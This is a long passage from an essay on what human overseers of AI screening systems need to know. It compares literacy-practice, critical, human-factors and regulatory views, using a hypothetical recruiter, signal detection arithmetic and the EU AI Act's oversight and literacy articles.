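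Nobody assigned these men to learn the script, so those who already explained things well may have been more likely to learn it. But that can't easily account for the listening test, where the advantage appeared only with the units that the script uses. The study is good evidence that people get better at what they do with a text and at closely related tasks, and that reading doesn't improve thinking in general.

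Some literacy skills may still apply beyond the setting where people learn them. Scribner and Cole expected skills to spread more widely where people use writing for many different purposes, and they thought it might be possible to identify a common core. But they thought a "fixed inventory of skills", tested apart from any real use, would be of little use to education policy. By this reasoning, a recruiter might learn something general about supervising AI systems by supervising several quite different ones, whereas taking a course and passing a quiz would mainly give practice in studying and taking tests.

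### What firefighters and ambulance officers learned

Annemaree Lloyd, an Australian information researcher, applied this view to the workplace. Her studies come closer than any others in the literacy tradition to describing an overseer's job, because they concern people who have to read a changing situation, decide whether the usual procedure fits it, and act in time. *Recasting information literacy as sociocultural practice* (Lloyd, 2007) reports on 14 firefighters and 15 ambulance officers in New South Wales. Lloyd interviewed novices and experienced workers in two rounds, observed them in training and at work, and asked them to comment on the transcripts and her analysis.

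Novices first learned rules and procedures from manuals, and their service tested them against its own standards. Lloyd says this taught them to act as practitioners, but they could not yet become practitioners because they had never faced a real emergency and had little contact with people who had.

Once novice firefighters joined a station, they learned mostly from colleagues, who told stories about past jobs and went over what had happened. The novices compared how others worked with what the manual said, and sometimes came to doubt the manual. *Corporeality and practice theory* (Lloyd, 2010) describes a fire station where the officer in charge set each newcomer basic tasks, found out what they didn't know, and sent them to a firefighter who could teach it.

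They also learned from the scene itself, through their senses. One worker told Lloyd that on the job, "you don't say hey that's loud, you say hey there's a warning sound". In *Informed Bodies*, Lloyd calls the firefighters' version of this ability "fire sense". They found it hard to put into writing, so they passed it on by talking and by showing one another.

Lloyd concluded that librarians' definitions of information literacy, which are mostly about finding and evaluating texts, left out much of what made these people competent. The crew decided together what counted as information (a smell, a story, a paragraph in the manual) and which of these to believe when they conflicted. In *From Skills to Practice*, Lloyd (2011) therefore describes information literacy as the "collective possession" of a workplace that newcomers gradually come to share. She also points out that the standard lists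 begin with recognising that one needs information, whereas managers often give employees tasks that someone else has already defined. The recruiter is in this position, since the list of recommended applicants arrives whether or not anyone has asked a question. In *Trapped between a Rock and a Hard Place*, another 2011 article, Lloyd traces the dispute between "skills" and "practice" to workplace research like this.

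These are small studies based on interviews and observation. Lloyd didn't measure whether workers who learned more from their colleagues made better decisions, so her evidence is about how people come to be accepted as competent, and only indirectly about how competent they are. Emergency workers also get feedback that the recruiter lacks. A firefighter who misjudges a room often finds out within minutes, but nothing alerts a recruiter to a wrongly rejected applicant. Experienced recruiters may have a good sense of what a promising CV looks like but no sense of the system's errors, because they have never seen most of them.

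### The critical strand

Paulo Freire taught adults to read in north-eastern Brazil in the early 1960s, when the law barred illiterate people from voting. He chose words from the learners' lives. A group might look at a picture of a building site and talk about who builds houses and who can afford them before learning to read *tijolo* ("brick"). In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1968) he attacked the "banking" model of education, in which teachers deposit facts in passive students. Freire thought that poor people often took their poverty for a fact of nature. He wanted learning to read to show them that other people had created their poverty and that they themselves could change it.

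Douglas Kellner and Jeff Share, two American education scholars, brought Freire's aims into media teaching in a series of articles from 2005 onwards. Their version of critical media literacy has five core ideas: people construct media messages, the techniques they use have their own conventions, different audiences read the same message differently, messages carry values, and the organisations behind them usually want profit or power. Kellner and Share criticised American media educators who tried to keep politics out of the classroom, an approach they thought left existing power relations unexamined.

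Recent writing on AI draws on both Street and the critical tradition. *Beyond the Tool* (2025), published in LLRX, a web journal for lawyers and librarians, treats the belief that AI will inevitably improve education as a new form of the autonomous model. It argues that people should learn to use a tool and also ask who created it, whose values its design embodies, and who benefits or suffers from its use. *Critical GenAI Literacy* (Rapanta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), an article by nineteen scholars, likewise concludes that technical skills are not enough and that learners should question the part generative AI plays in producing knowledge. In *Conceptualizing critical AI literacy in writing education*, Sun (2026) argues that discussions of AI literacy focus too much on knowledge of tools and too little on how power works, and develops the point through a case study of five Chinese students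 writing in English.

In *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, Sano-Franchini suggests a more specific exercise, "critical interface analysis", which means slowing down to examine the screen through which people use an AI system, along with the place and the bodies involved. The recruiter could do this in an afternoon. The screen has labels for "recommend" and "reject" but none for "unsure". Somebody chose those labels, and the choice probably affects how often recruiters open a rejected file.

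This kind of critique becomes more useful to overseers when they apply it to the numbers. The vendor in the example can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 93.5 per cent. A critical reader would ask who chose accuracy as the measure. Since only 125 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job, a system that rejected everybody would be 87.5 per cent accurate. Suppose the vendor had set a lower threshold, so that the system recommended 200 applicants, of whom 100 were suitable. It would then reject 25 suitable people instead of 45. But it would also recommend 100 unsuitable ones, and its accuracy would fall to 87.5 per cent, the same as if it rejected everybody.

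The choice of measure is therefore partly a choice about whose losses count. An unsuitable applicant on the list wastes some of the recruiter's time. A suitable applicant left off the list loses the chance of a job, and the company never learns what it missed. Accuracy weights these two errors equally. The vendor's customers notice only the first kind, which gives the vendor a reason to prefer the higher threshold even if nobody there wishes applicants any harm. To see this, the recruiter needs some arithmetic, but also the habit of asking whom each error harms.

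The same habit leads people to ask whether the company should use the system at all. The company might do better to ask applicants three questions about the work, or to advertise the job in a way that attracts 300 applications instead of 1,000. The frameworks for schools do include judging when to use AI, but critical scholars put more weight on the possibility that it should never be used for a particular task, and on who has the authority to decide that.

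Critique can show the recruiter that a vendor profits from a system, which is a reason to check it and gives some idea of where to look. But the vendor's profit is poor evidence of how often the system fails, because a charity's system could fail more often.

### Adding the operation of systems to media literacy

Most critical writers describe what people should question but say less about what they should do when operating a system. Four researchers at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, have tried to fill this gap. In *Automated Media*, Claes, Jacques and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work on algorithms and literacy for concentrating on average users' everyday habits, neglecting the interface and the setting, and mostly teaching people to protect themselves.

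Claes and colleagues start from an existing model of media literacy, which combines four tasks (reading, writing, navigating and organising) with three aspects of media (informational, technical and social). Someone who "reads" the technical side of a recommendation system, for example, understands roughly how it learns from data. They argue that automation changes the work itself. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, they say that a user becomes an operator, who manages what goes into the machine and what comes out instead of performing the task.

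The operator does three kinds of work. Implementation means configuring a system, monitoring its behaviour and correcting it when something goes wrong. Orchestration means combining several systems, either in a chain, where one system's output becomes the next one's input, or side by side on the same task. Evaluation means running trials, comparing systems, keeping records of past results and checking whether a system keeps working well over the long term.

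For the recruiter, implementation might mean noticing that the system rejects more people after someone rewords the job description. Orchestration might mean running two screening systems on the same applications and reading the ones they disagree on. To evaluate the system, the recruiter could run it on the old applications of people the company hired and compare the results with how well they did the job, although this would leave out everyone the company turned down.

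This proposal comes nearer to describing oversight than any other from media-literacy scholars. But Claes and colleagues present it as theory. They call the three activities preliminary, and they still want to know how people make such evaluations in practice, "if they do". They don't say how many trial runs are enough. An operator and an overseer also have somewhat different aims, since an operator adjusts a system until it produces something useful, while an overseer sometimes has to conclude that it shouldn't run.

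### Buckingham's objection

Readers could fairly ask whether running two screening systems side by side is still "literacy". David Buckingham, a British scholar of media education, objected in the 2000s that the word had become a vague synonym for competence or skill. By then people were writing about economic, emotional and even spiritual literacy. He thought educators liked the word partly for its prestige. But he did not want to abandon it, and argued that digital literacy should include a critical understanding of media as well as the ability to operate them.

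The term "AI" is no more precise than "literacy". Gu and Ericson note that it referred to search algorithms in the 1950s, expert systems in the 1980s and machine learning in the 2000s, and that it now often means large language models. An employer who asks for "AI literacy" is therefore using two words whose meanings have both changed over time.

Scholars who study literacy as a practice can accept much of Buckingham's point, since Street distrusted the word "literacy" on its own too. But the objection also counts against Lloyd. If information literacy includes reading the sound of a fire, it is hard to say what part of a firefighter's skill the term leaves out, and a term that covers a whole job can't help define what the job requires.

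### Can a local practice set a standard?

If literacy depends on the setting, as the practice view holds, a recruiter who is competent at one company may be incompetent at the next. It isn't obvious that an employer or regulator could set any standard that applies to both.

Deborah Brandt and Katie Clinton, whom Street quotes at length, raised a version of this worry in 2002. They argued that researchers like him exaggerated the power of local settings, because people seldom invent their own literacy practices and mostly adopt forms and technologies that others designed elsewhere for other purposes. Screening software fits this description well, since a vendor chooses the labels and the threshold and may sell the same product to hundreds of companies.

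Street agreed with most of this, but denied that a literacy from far away is therefore neutral. He cited research in New Guinea, where missionaries introduced reading and writing and villagers adapted them to local circumstances. Companies adapt software in a similar way. At one company, "reject" may mean that nobody opens the application again, while at another it may mean that a second recruiter reads it. A general standard could still require every overseer to know what happens to a rejected application, even though the answer would vary between companies.

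The emergency services suggest a more practical reply. They had common standards that novices had to meet before they worked at a station. In ambulance officers' practical assessments, one officer carried out the assessment while another ticked off each required skill on a list. One officer told Lloyd that they depended on their colleagues to check that they were working correctly. An employer could similarly give all overseers one basic test and then supervise them for a period on the particular system. Lloyd has also called information literacy a "meta-competency", in *Information literacy landscapes*, which suggests that the ability to learn one's way around a new workplace might itself be general. It is hard to see how an employer would test for that, except by putting someone in a new workplace and observing whether they learn their way around it.

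I find a different difficulty more serious.

In Lloyd's account, the members of a working community decide among themselves what competent practice is. That may be reasonable for a fire crew, which tests its shared beliefs against real fires every week, but a community can be wrong about a machine for years. If every recruiter at the company believes the system is fair to people with career breaks, a newcomer who adopts this belief has joined the practice successfully but is mistaken. Someone has to count rejections to discover that the system rejects 75 per cent of suitable applicants with career breaks.

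### Does critique help with the next case?

Suppose the system has rejected an applicant who spent fourteen months out of work. A recruiter with a critical education will suspect that the system penalised the gap. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether this person could run a warehouse shift, and it could easily lead the recruiter to the wrong decision. Suppose 200 of the 900 rejected applicants had taken a long career break, and 30 of those 200 are suitable. A recruiter who overruled the system for all 200 would correct 30 errors and make 170 new ones.

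The suspicion is much more useful for deciding which files to read. On average, thirty randomly chosen rejected applications include one or two suitable people, while thirty from people with career breaks include four or five. The recruiter would still have to read some of the other rejected applications to find out whether the system treats the two groups differently. Even so, critique lets the recruiter rescue about three times as many good applicants in the same time, if the recruiter can recognise them.

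Critical scholars could also reply that how a recruiter handles the next applicant is the wrong thing to worry about. If a system shouldn't be in use, a recruiter who corrects a few of its errors each week may only make it look acceptable and prolong its use. This argument is strong where someone can act on it. But a recruiter who can't switch the system off still has to decide about each applicant, and the applicant is better off if the recruiter decides well.

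### What the recruiter would learn

A recruiter trained on these principles would spend less time in a classroom. They would begin with the manual and a basic test, then sit with an experienced colleague and review old cases where the two of them disagreed, or where the colleague disagreed with the system. They would spend a few days in the warehouse to see what supervisors do. When the company hired someone the system had rejected, the recruiter would find out months later how that person had done, which is about as close as this job comes to direct feedback.

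They would also learn to ask the vendor why it reports accuracy, to ask the company who loses when the system is wrong, and to say when they think the company should stop using it. In *Chasing Frankenstein's monster*, Lloyd considers how algorithms affect people's ability to act, and argues for a kind of information literacy that encourages people to examine algorithms more deeply. Whether the recruiter can do this depends largely on the employer. A new recruiter will learn to skip rejected files from a colleague who has stopped reading them, and will soon stop asking awkward questions if their manager dislikes them. According to an article in *Information Matters*, critical practice doesn't emerge automatically, and needs institutional support and room to act. Without these, training the recruiter to ask such questions mostly makes them responsible for problems they have no power to fix.

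## The view that oversight needs knowledge of the task and the particular system

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and some psychologists and lawyers would start with the recruiter's job instead of with literacy. The recruiter has to notice when this screening system misjudges an applicant for a warehouse post, which requires knowing what warehouse supervisors do, how the system tends to fail, and what to do when it does. These researchers agree with Lloyd that competence is specific to a setting, but they think an outsider can write much of it down and measure whether someone has it.

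### Why critical thinking depends on the subject

Almost all literacy frameworks aim to get people to think critically about AI. The American psychologist Daniel Willingham denies that critical thinking is a skill people can learn once and apply to anything. Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, quotes him describing it as "a type of thought that even 3-year-olds can engage in", and one that trained scientists can fail at. People do it well when they know a lot about the subject.

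Willingham concedes that people can learn strategies for directing their own thinking, such as looking for another explanation, and that these make critical thinking more likely. But carrying them out takes knowledge and practice. Suppose the system rejects an applicant who has had four jobs in three years. A recruiter who has learned the strategy will wonder whether there is an innocent explanation. One who also knows warehouse work will remember that many warehouses hire extra staff before Christmas and let them go in January, and will check whether the dates fit.

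Hendrick, who writes about teaching, turns this argument against AI literacy. He looks for anything in the 2025 AILit draft's definition that doesn't already belong to another subject. He argues that knowing how AI works belongs to mathematics, statistics and computer science, and that creating with AI takes knowledge of composition or visual design, depending on what the pupil is making. The draft also mentions "future-ready attitudes", which he thinks nobody can teach or assess. He concludes that nothing distinctive is left.

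Hendrick's argument proves less than he wants it to. A first-aid course teaches nothing that doctors don't already know, but it is still useful because it picks out what a bystander needs. Hendrick wants pupils to learn about probability, how training data shape a system's outputs, and what such systems can and can't do, which would make a respectable course in AI literacy. His argument is stronger against the idea that such a course prepares people to evaluate AI outputs on any subject. This fits Scribner and Cole's finding that the advantages the Vai gained from their script were in tasks close to the ones they used it for. A recruiter who knows nothing about warehouses can't tell whether "reject" is the right answer, however well they understand machine learning.

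### Placing oversight above literacy

Other researchers keep the term "AI literacy" but define it more narrowly. In *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development*, Islam, Morshed and Islam (2026) adapt Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals, to arrange competence with AI in six levels, from recognising AI to governing it. They count only the levels up to applying AI as AI literacy, and class those from analysis to governance as advanced competence or expertise. They also say that citizens need to know what AI is and where they meet it, professionals need to know how to run and evaluate AI systems, and policymakers need to know why the systems behave as they do and what the consequences are.

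Islam and colleagues surveyed 300 people in various occupations and found strong technical awareness but little readiness to deal with ethics and governance. This fits the idea that people can reach the lower levels without the higher ones. However, where AI literacy ends is a matter of definition. Long and Magerko included critical evaluation in AI literacy in 2020, while Islam and colleagues excluded it, though not entirely consistently, since they also describe AI literacy as a "governance capacity".

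The boundary could still be useful to an employer. A company that accepts it can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as evidence that someone can oversee a screening system.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply adding a person to an automated decision doesn't ensure better outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, tried to work out what else is needed. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions.

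*Causal power* means the overseer can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result. A broken stop button doesn't provide this power, and neither do objections that the company ignores. The recruiter can overrule the system on any application but can only ask the company to stop using the system.

*Epistemic access* means that the overseer understands roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what effect each would have.

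*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the work is so uneventful that any normal person would start daydreaming, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of their own.

*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who supervised a university's admissions system could overrule it to make its decisions worse. Sterz and colleagues also describe a milder problem that affects our recruiter. Someone whose job is to invite the best candidates may be reluctant to invite apparently weaker ones, even when this is the only way to correct an unfair result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that employers can't rule out bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the work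 satisfying.

Only epistemic access is directly about knowledge, and most of that knowledge concerns one system in one situation. Sterz and colleagues assume that the overseer can use a computer and knows what a stop button is, so they treat functional literacy as a starting point. They leave more room for critical literacy, saying that some risks are impossible to assess without social or cultural knowledge. A recruiter who has never thought about who takes long career breaks, and why, might look at the pattern in the rejections and see nothing wrong with it.

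Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of their definition. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, and their four conditions already cover both. They still doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. They think training could help with all four conditions, while expertise in the task mainly improves epistemic access. Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't test it on working overseers. They also decline to say how much knowledge is "sufficient" for a given job.

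### A hiring system that mishears people

The need for system-specific knowledge is easier to see in an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a system that assesses recorded job interviews. One part transcribes what applicants say, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores their suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. If the sound is poor, the transcript contains mistakes, and more of them if the applicant's first language isn't English. These mistakes can lower the score.

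A manager who is an excellent judge of interviews would see only a low score. A course in AI literacy might have taught the manager that such systems can be unfair to people with foreign accents. That is true and might make the manager uneasy, but the manager still wouldn't know which applicants' words the system had transcribed wrongly. To find out, the manager has to know that the system scores a transcript of the interview, and has to look at that transcript.

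Gaube and colleagues therefore give the manager a tool that shows the sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant. They give a technician a tool that compares scores across groups of applicants over time. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. These three roles need different training, so giving everyone the same AI literacy course would be wasteful.

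They divide monitoring into three steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The manager without the transcript fails at the first step. A manager who has the transcript but never opens it fails at the second, and one who reads a garbled answer and concludes that the applicant was confused fails at the third. More knowledge helps mostly with the last two steps.

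### Suspicion and discernment

An overseer may catch many errors because they are good at recognizing them or because they are quick to report anything suspicious. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signals are the system's errors. *Sensitivity* is how well an overseer can detect errors, and *response bias* is how inclined the overseer is to report one on given evidence. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the overseer should catch.

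The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer flags. Anyone can reach a hit rate of 100 per cent by flagging everything, so the hit rate means little without the other number. The standard measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

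The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. An overseer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose the vendor has improved the screening system, so that only 20 of its next 1,000 recommendations (to invite or to reject) are wrong. Three recruiters each check all 1,000.

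| Recruiter | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound outputs flagged, of 980 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 1.8 |
| More suspicious | 85% | 22% | 17 | about 216 | 1.8 |
| More discerning | 85% | 2% | 17 | about 20 | 3.1 |

For the ordinary recruiter, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.8. For the suspicious one, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(22%) is −0.77, so d′ is again about 1.8. The suspicious recruiter is no better at telling errors from sound outputs, but needs less evidence before objecting. They catch three more errors and also flag 118 more sound outputs. A manager who looked only at the errors caught would think them the better overseer.

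Researchers measure this readiness to object separately, with a number called the criterion, or c. It equals minus half the sum of the two z-scores, and a lower value means that someone objects more readily. The ordinary recruiter has a c of 0.38, and the suspicious one has a c of −0.13. Both formulas are standard in perception research and appear, for instance, in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* and *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*.

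The effect of flagging a file depends on what happens to it next. If the ordinary recruiter overrules the system on every file they flag, they leave 6 errors in place and add 98 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 104. The suspicious recruiter would raise it to about 219, and even the discerning recruiter would raise it slightly, to 23. When a system is right 98 per cent of the time, an objection to it is often mistaken, even if the person objecting is good at the job.

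The ordinary recruiter could respond by overruling only the outputs that look most plainly wrong. If every error counts the same, they could expect this to reduce the errors from 20 to about 19 at best. Treating a flag as a reason for a second look would usually make more sense. At three minutes a file, the second look would take the ordinary recruiter more than five and a half hours, the suspicious one nearly twelve, and the discerning one under two.

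Some errors are worse than others, so people can sensibly adjust their criterion to what is at stake. This is why the critical scholars' question of who loses by each kind of error matters here. If wrongly rejecting someone is much worse than inviting someone unsuitable, the recruiter should object to rejections more readily. But adjusting the criterion doesn't make the recruiter better at telling which rejections are wrong.

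The most precise argument for the human-factors view distinguishes between how well a recruiter can tell wrong AI outputs from correct ones (d′) and how readily they flag an output as wrong (the criterion). A general warning about biased AI will probably change the criterion. Knowing what the job involves, and which applicants this system tends to misjudge, could raise d′. Langer and colleagues say that features of the task, the system and the person may all affect both quantities, so experiments are needed to show what a given kind of training does.

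### Whether skill at the task is enough

There is some evidence that people who are good at a task also do better at it with AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone would be arrested again. In five of the datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Those who were more accurate on their own were also more accurate with the advice.

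Part of this result is almost automatic, because people who start ahead tend to stay ahead even if they ignore the AI. So the result doesn't show that skilled people are better at spotting the AI's mistakes, which overseers need to do.

People in general were poor at telling right advice from wrong. When the advice contradicted their first judgement, they mostly kept their own answer, rejecting 80 per cent of the wrong advice and 66 per cent of the right advice. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, far below the 1.8 of the imaginary recruiters.

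Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids the problem because nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about four and a half percentage points on average. The people involved only have to be good at the task, but the procedure works less well when they aren't. Compared with AI systems that explained their answers, it did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three were on the task of detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

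Task knowledge is also of limited help when the system is more accurate than the person overseeing it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital whose diagnostic tool, DocBot, is right in 90 per cent of cases, while its doctors are right in 80 per cent. It isn't obvious how these doctors could tell when to overrule DocBot. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctor and DocBot make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about 26 of every 100 cases, and DocBot will be right in about 18 of those. A doctor who always follows their own judgement lowers the accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, and one who always defers to DocBot has no effect on the diagnoses.

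Now suppose that ten of the 100 patients are children, and that five of DocBot's ten errors are in their cases. A doctor who knows this can decide the children's cases alone and leave the other 90 patients to DocBot. The doctor gets eight of the ten right and DocBot gets 85 of the 90 right, so their combined accuracy is 93 per cent. To achieve this, the doctor needs both medical skill and the knowledge that DocBot makes half its errors on children.

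However, Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and feedback, and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A recruiter who reads only the recommended applications will gradually forget what the others look like. The company could slow this by having the recruiter assess some applications without the system, but managers who bought the system to save time may object.

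### What the AI Act says about overseers' knowledge

The EU's AI Act deals with general AI literacy and the more specific competence for overseers in different articles.

Article 3(56), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. It applies to providers such as the vendor, deployers such as the logistics company, and affected persons such as the applicants. A definition that has to suit all of them could hardly describe the recruiter's job, and it doesn't mention monitoring or overruling a system.

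The definition does refer to each party's "respective rights and obligations", so a lawyer could argue that an overseer's literacy includes whatever an overseer's duties require. In *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) takes a similar approach to courts and law firms, arguing that each field needs its own research because literacy under the Act depends on context. The article includes a questionnaire that legal organisations can use to assess the risks and benefits of a particular system. If everyone read the Act like this, the disagreement between the literacy view and the human-factors view would be largely about terminology, because the recruiter would have to learn about career breaks either way.

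Article 4 is the duty to support the development of AI literacy, which the European Union softened in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas traces the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission had proposed removing the duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a milder form. The amended article expressly states that it doesn't require a specific level of literacy from anyone. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes this as pragmatic. The logistics company could therefore probably comply by giving the recruiter a suitable course, even if the recruiter learned very little from it.

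Article 14 is much closer to the job. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
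- decide not to use the system, or overrule it
- stop it

Most of these concern a particular system. A general course could most easily teach the second, although being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it is very specific about a stop button but very vague about what it means to understand a system, and because it singles out automation bias from many other psychological problems, such as exhaustion. It also omits understanding the system's inputs. In the interview example, the fault is in the input, so an overseer who understood only the score would miss it.

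AlgoSoc explains that Article 26(2) requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It adds that when a system advises professionals, the overseer will typically be the person who uses it. This is a stricter test than Article 4 because the task determines how much competence is necessary. Article 26(2) also lists authority separately from competence, much as Sterz and colleagues separate causal power from knowledge.

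Recital 91 describes the competence that overseers need as including, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but aren't binding by themselves.) The legislators therefore treated literacy as one part of an overseer's competence, alongside training and authority. Under the recital, overseers should still have an adequate level of literacy, but since the amendment, the article on literacy no longer sets a level for anybody.

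The stricter articles don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Even then, according to Cuatrecasas, a type of system that is lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without additional obligations until its design changes significantly. The recruiter could therefore oversee the present system for years with Article 4 as the company's main legal duty concerning the recruiter's knowledge of AI.

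Interface tries to join these provisions through three levels of workplace literacy, and it recommends different evidence for each. For general awareness, a record that training took place is enough. For people who use AI in their work, the employer should also explain in writing how the training fits their roles and risks. Overseers are the only group for whom Interface asks the employer to document an assessment of what the person can do. The level depends on role, not seniority, so a director who never uses the screening system could stay at the lowest level.

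### The reply that knowledge of a system goes out of date

People who favour general literacy can reasonably reply that companies update AI systems often, so knowledge of a particular system may be wrong after the next update. The 2025 draft of AILit referred to "durable skills", which are an advantage if the alternative is retraining every overseer several times a year.

Outdated knowledge can be worse than none. Suppose the recruiter has learned that the screening system is unfair to people with career breaks, and always reads 30 rejected applications from that group. At first, the recruiter finds four or five suitable people each time. Then the vendor corrects the fault, and the system wrongly rejects only five such applicants instead of 30. The recruiter's 30 files will now contain about one suitable person. If the update has also made the system unfair to applicants who trained abroad,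 the recruiter is checking the wrong group, and has good reason from experience to continue.

A system's performance can also change even if nobody modifies it, which Gaube and colleagues call model drift. For example, if applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, a system that learned from older CVs may begin to favour those who use the best chatbot. A recruiter with a general education in AI might expect something like this, but one who had learned only a list of the system's known faults would have no reason to.

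But general literacy also goes out of date. Hendrick calls it a moving target, because the technology changes faster than anyone can write a curriculum. Many people learned to recognise AI-generated pictures by counting the fingers, which worked for a year or two. The habit of asking where a system fails now, and what the evidence is, stays useful for longer. Media and information literacy can reasonably be said to teach that habit, but answering those questions for a particular system requires checking a sample of its recent outputs, which is a separate skill.

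Knowledge of the task probably lasts longest. Warehouse supervisors will need to organise shifts and keep people safe whichever version of the software the company uses. So the objection counts against only part of what the human-factors researchers want overseers to know, and that part may be fairly easy to renew. The vendor could send a page of known changes with each update, and the company could test the recruiter on a few dozen old applications whose right answers it already knows.

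Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots of large aircraft hold a general licence and also need a separate qualification for each type they fly. An employer could likewise ask for general AI literacy once and a shorter qualification for each system. The comparison has a weakness, because a vendor can change a screening system between one vacancy and the next, whereas an aircraft rarely changes type so quickly. Unless someone tells the recruiter about the change, they won't know that their qualification is out of date.

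## The view that individual knowledge cannot carry oversight

Some researchers in law, media policy and the social study of technology think that individual overseers can't solve many of the difficulties of oversight. A recruiter, for example, can't allow for a system update that nobody has mentioned. Employers, vendors and regulators choose the system, set the deadlines and keep the records, so they determine much of its safety before the recruiter sees any applications. On this view, asking what the overseer should know is the wrong way to make these systems safe, and may even make matters worse by drawing attention away from those who could do more.

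### The precedent in British media policy

Media scholars have described something similar. In 2003 the British Parliament merged five regulators into the Office of Communications (Ofcom), which covers broadcasting and telecommunications. Livingstone and Lunt's *Representing citizens and consumers in media and communications regulation* describes a deliberate move from commands towards a "lighter touch". Stephen Carter, then Ofcom's chief executive, said there was no longer a place for a regulator "determining what people 'ought' to have".

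Politicians argued at length over whom Ofcom should serve. The draft bill referred to "customers", and the next version to "consumers". The House of Lords then defeated the government and added "citizens", meaning the public as a community with interests such as democracy and culture. Ofcom soon merged the two terms into "citizen-consumers" and named competition as a way of serving both.

Parliament also gave Ofcom a duty to promote media literacy. Wallis (2012), in *Regulator and educator*, finds this educational task surprising in a law that otherwise mostly merged regulators and loosened media ownership rules. One explanation is that the government expected audiences to protect themselves from material it would no longer control so closely. MeCCSA, an association of British media scholars, described the Act in its *Response to consultation on Ofcom's strategy and priorities* as "shifting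 responsibility for media content from the government to the home". Livingstone, in *Media literacy*, later observed that governments favour literacy partly because it is far less controversial than regulating the internet.

Promoting literacy gave ministers an answer when people asked what would protect audiences. It probably didn't cause the deregulation, which the government wanted anyway.

The rules changed quickly, but skills take years to develop. A decade after the Act, *Media literacy and the Communications Act* (Livingstone and Wang, 2013) found little recent improvement in adults' and children's knowledge, especially in their critical literacy. This doesn't prove that teaching couldn't have worked, because Britain may hardly have tried it. *Media literacy* (Wallis and Buckingham, 2019) reports that Parliament never defined the term and that the policy shrank over time.

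### When people learn to doubt

The American technology scholar danah boyd (2018), in *You Think You Want Media Literacy Do You*, raised a different worry. Media literacy asks people to doubt what they see, and the many Americans who already distrust the news can easily take a lesson on media bias as proof that journalists lie. The Russian state broadcaster RT once ran advertisements under the slogan "question more", which a media teacher could also have used. One of the advertisements asked how reliable the evidence for man-made climate change was.

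Doubt also gives other people an opening to offer their own explanations. One example in boyd's talk is the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Three years earlier, he had looked up a news story he didn't understand, searched for a phrase he had found on Wikipedia, and reached a racist website that offered him a new explanation of the world. One extreme case can't show how often this happens, and boyd doesn't try to measure it.

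Still, boyd doesn't want to give up on education. Students could study their own minds instead, for example how readily they accept evidence that suits them and overlook what they aren't looking for. But boyd concedes that people who know someone is manipulating them can't always resist it. Noula (2018), an education researcher at the London School of Economics, disagreed with boyd and thought people still need media literacy, along with other remedies.

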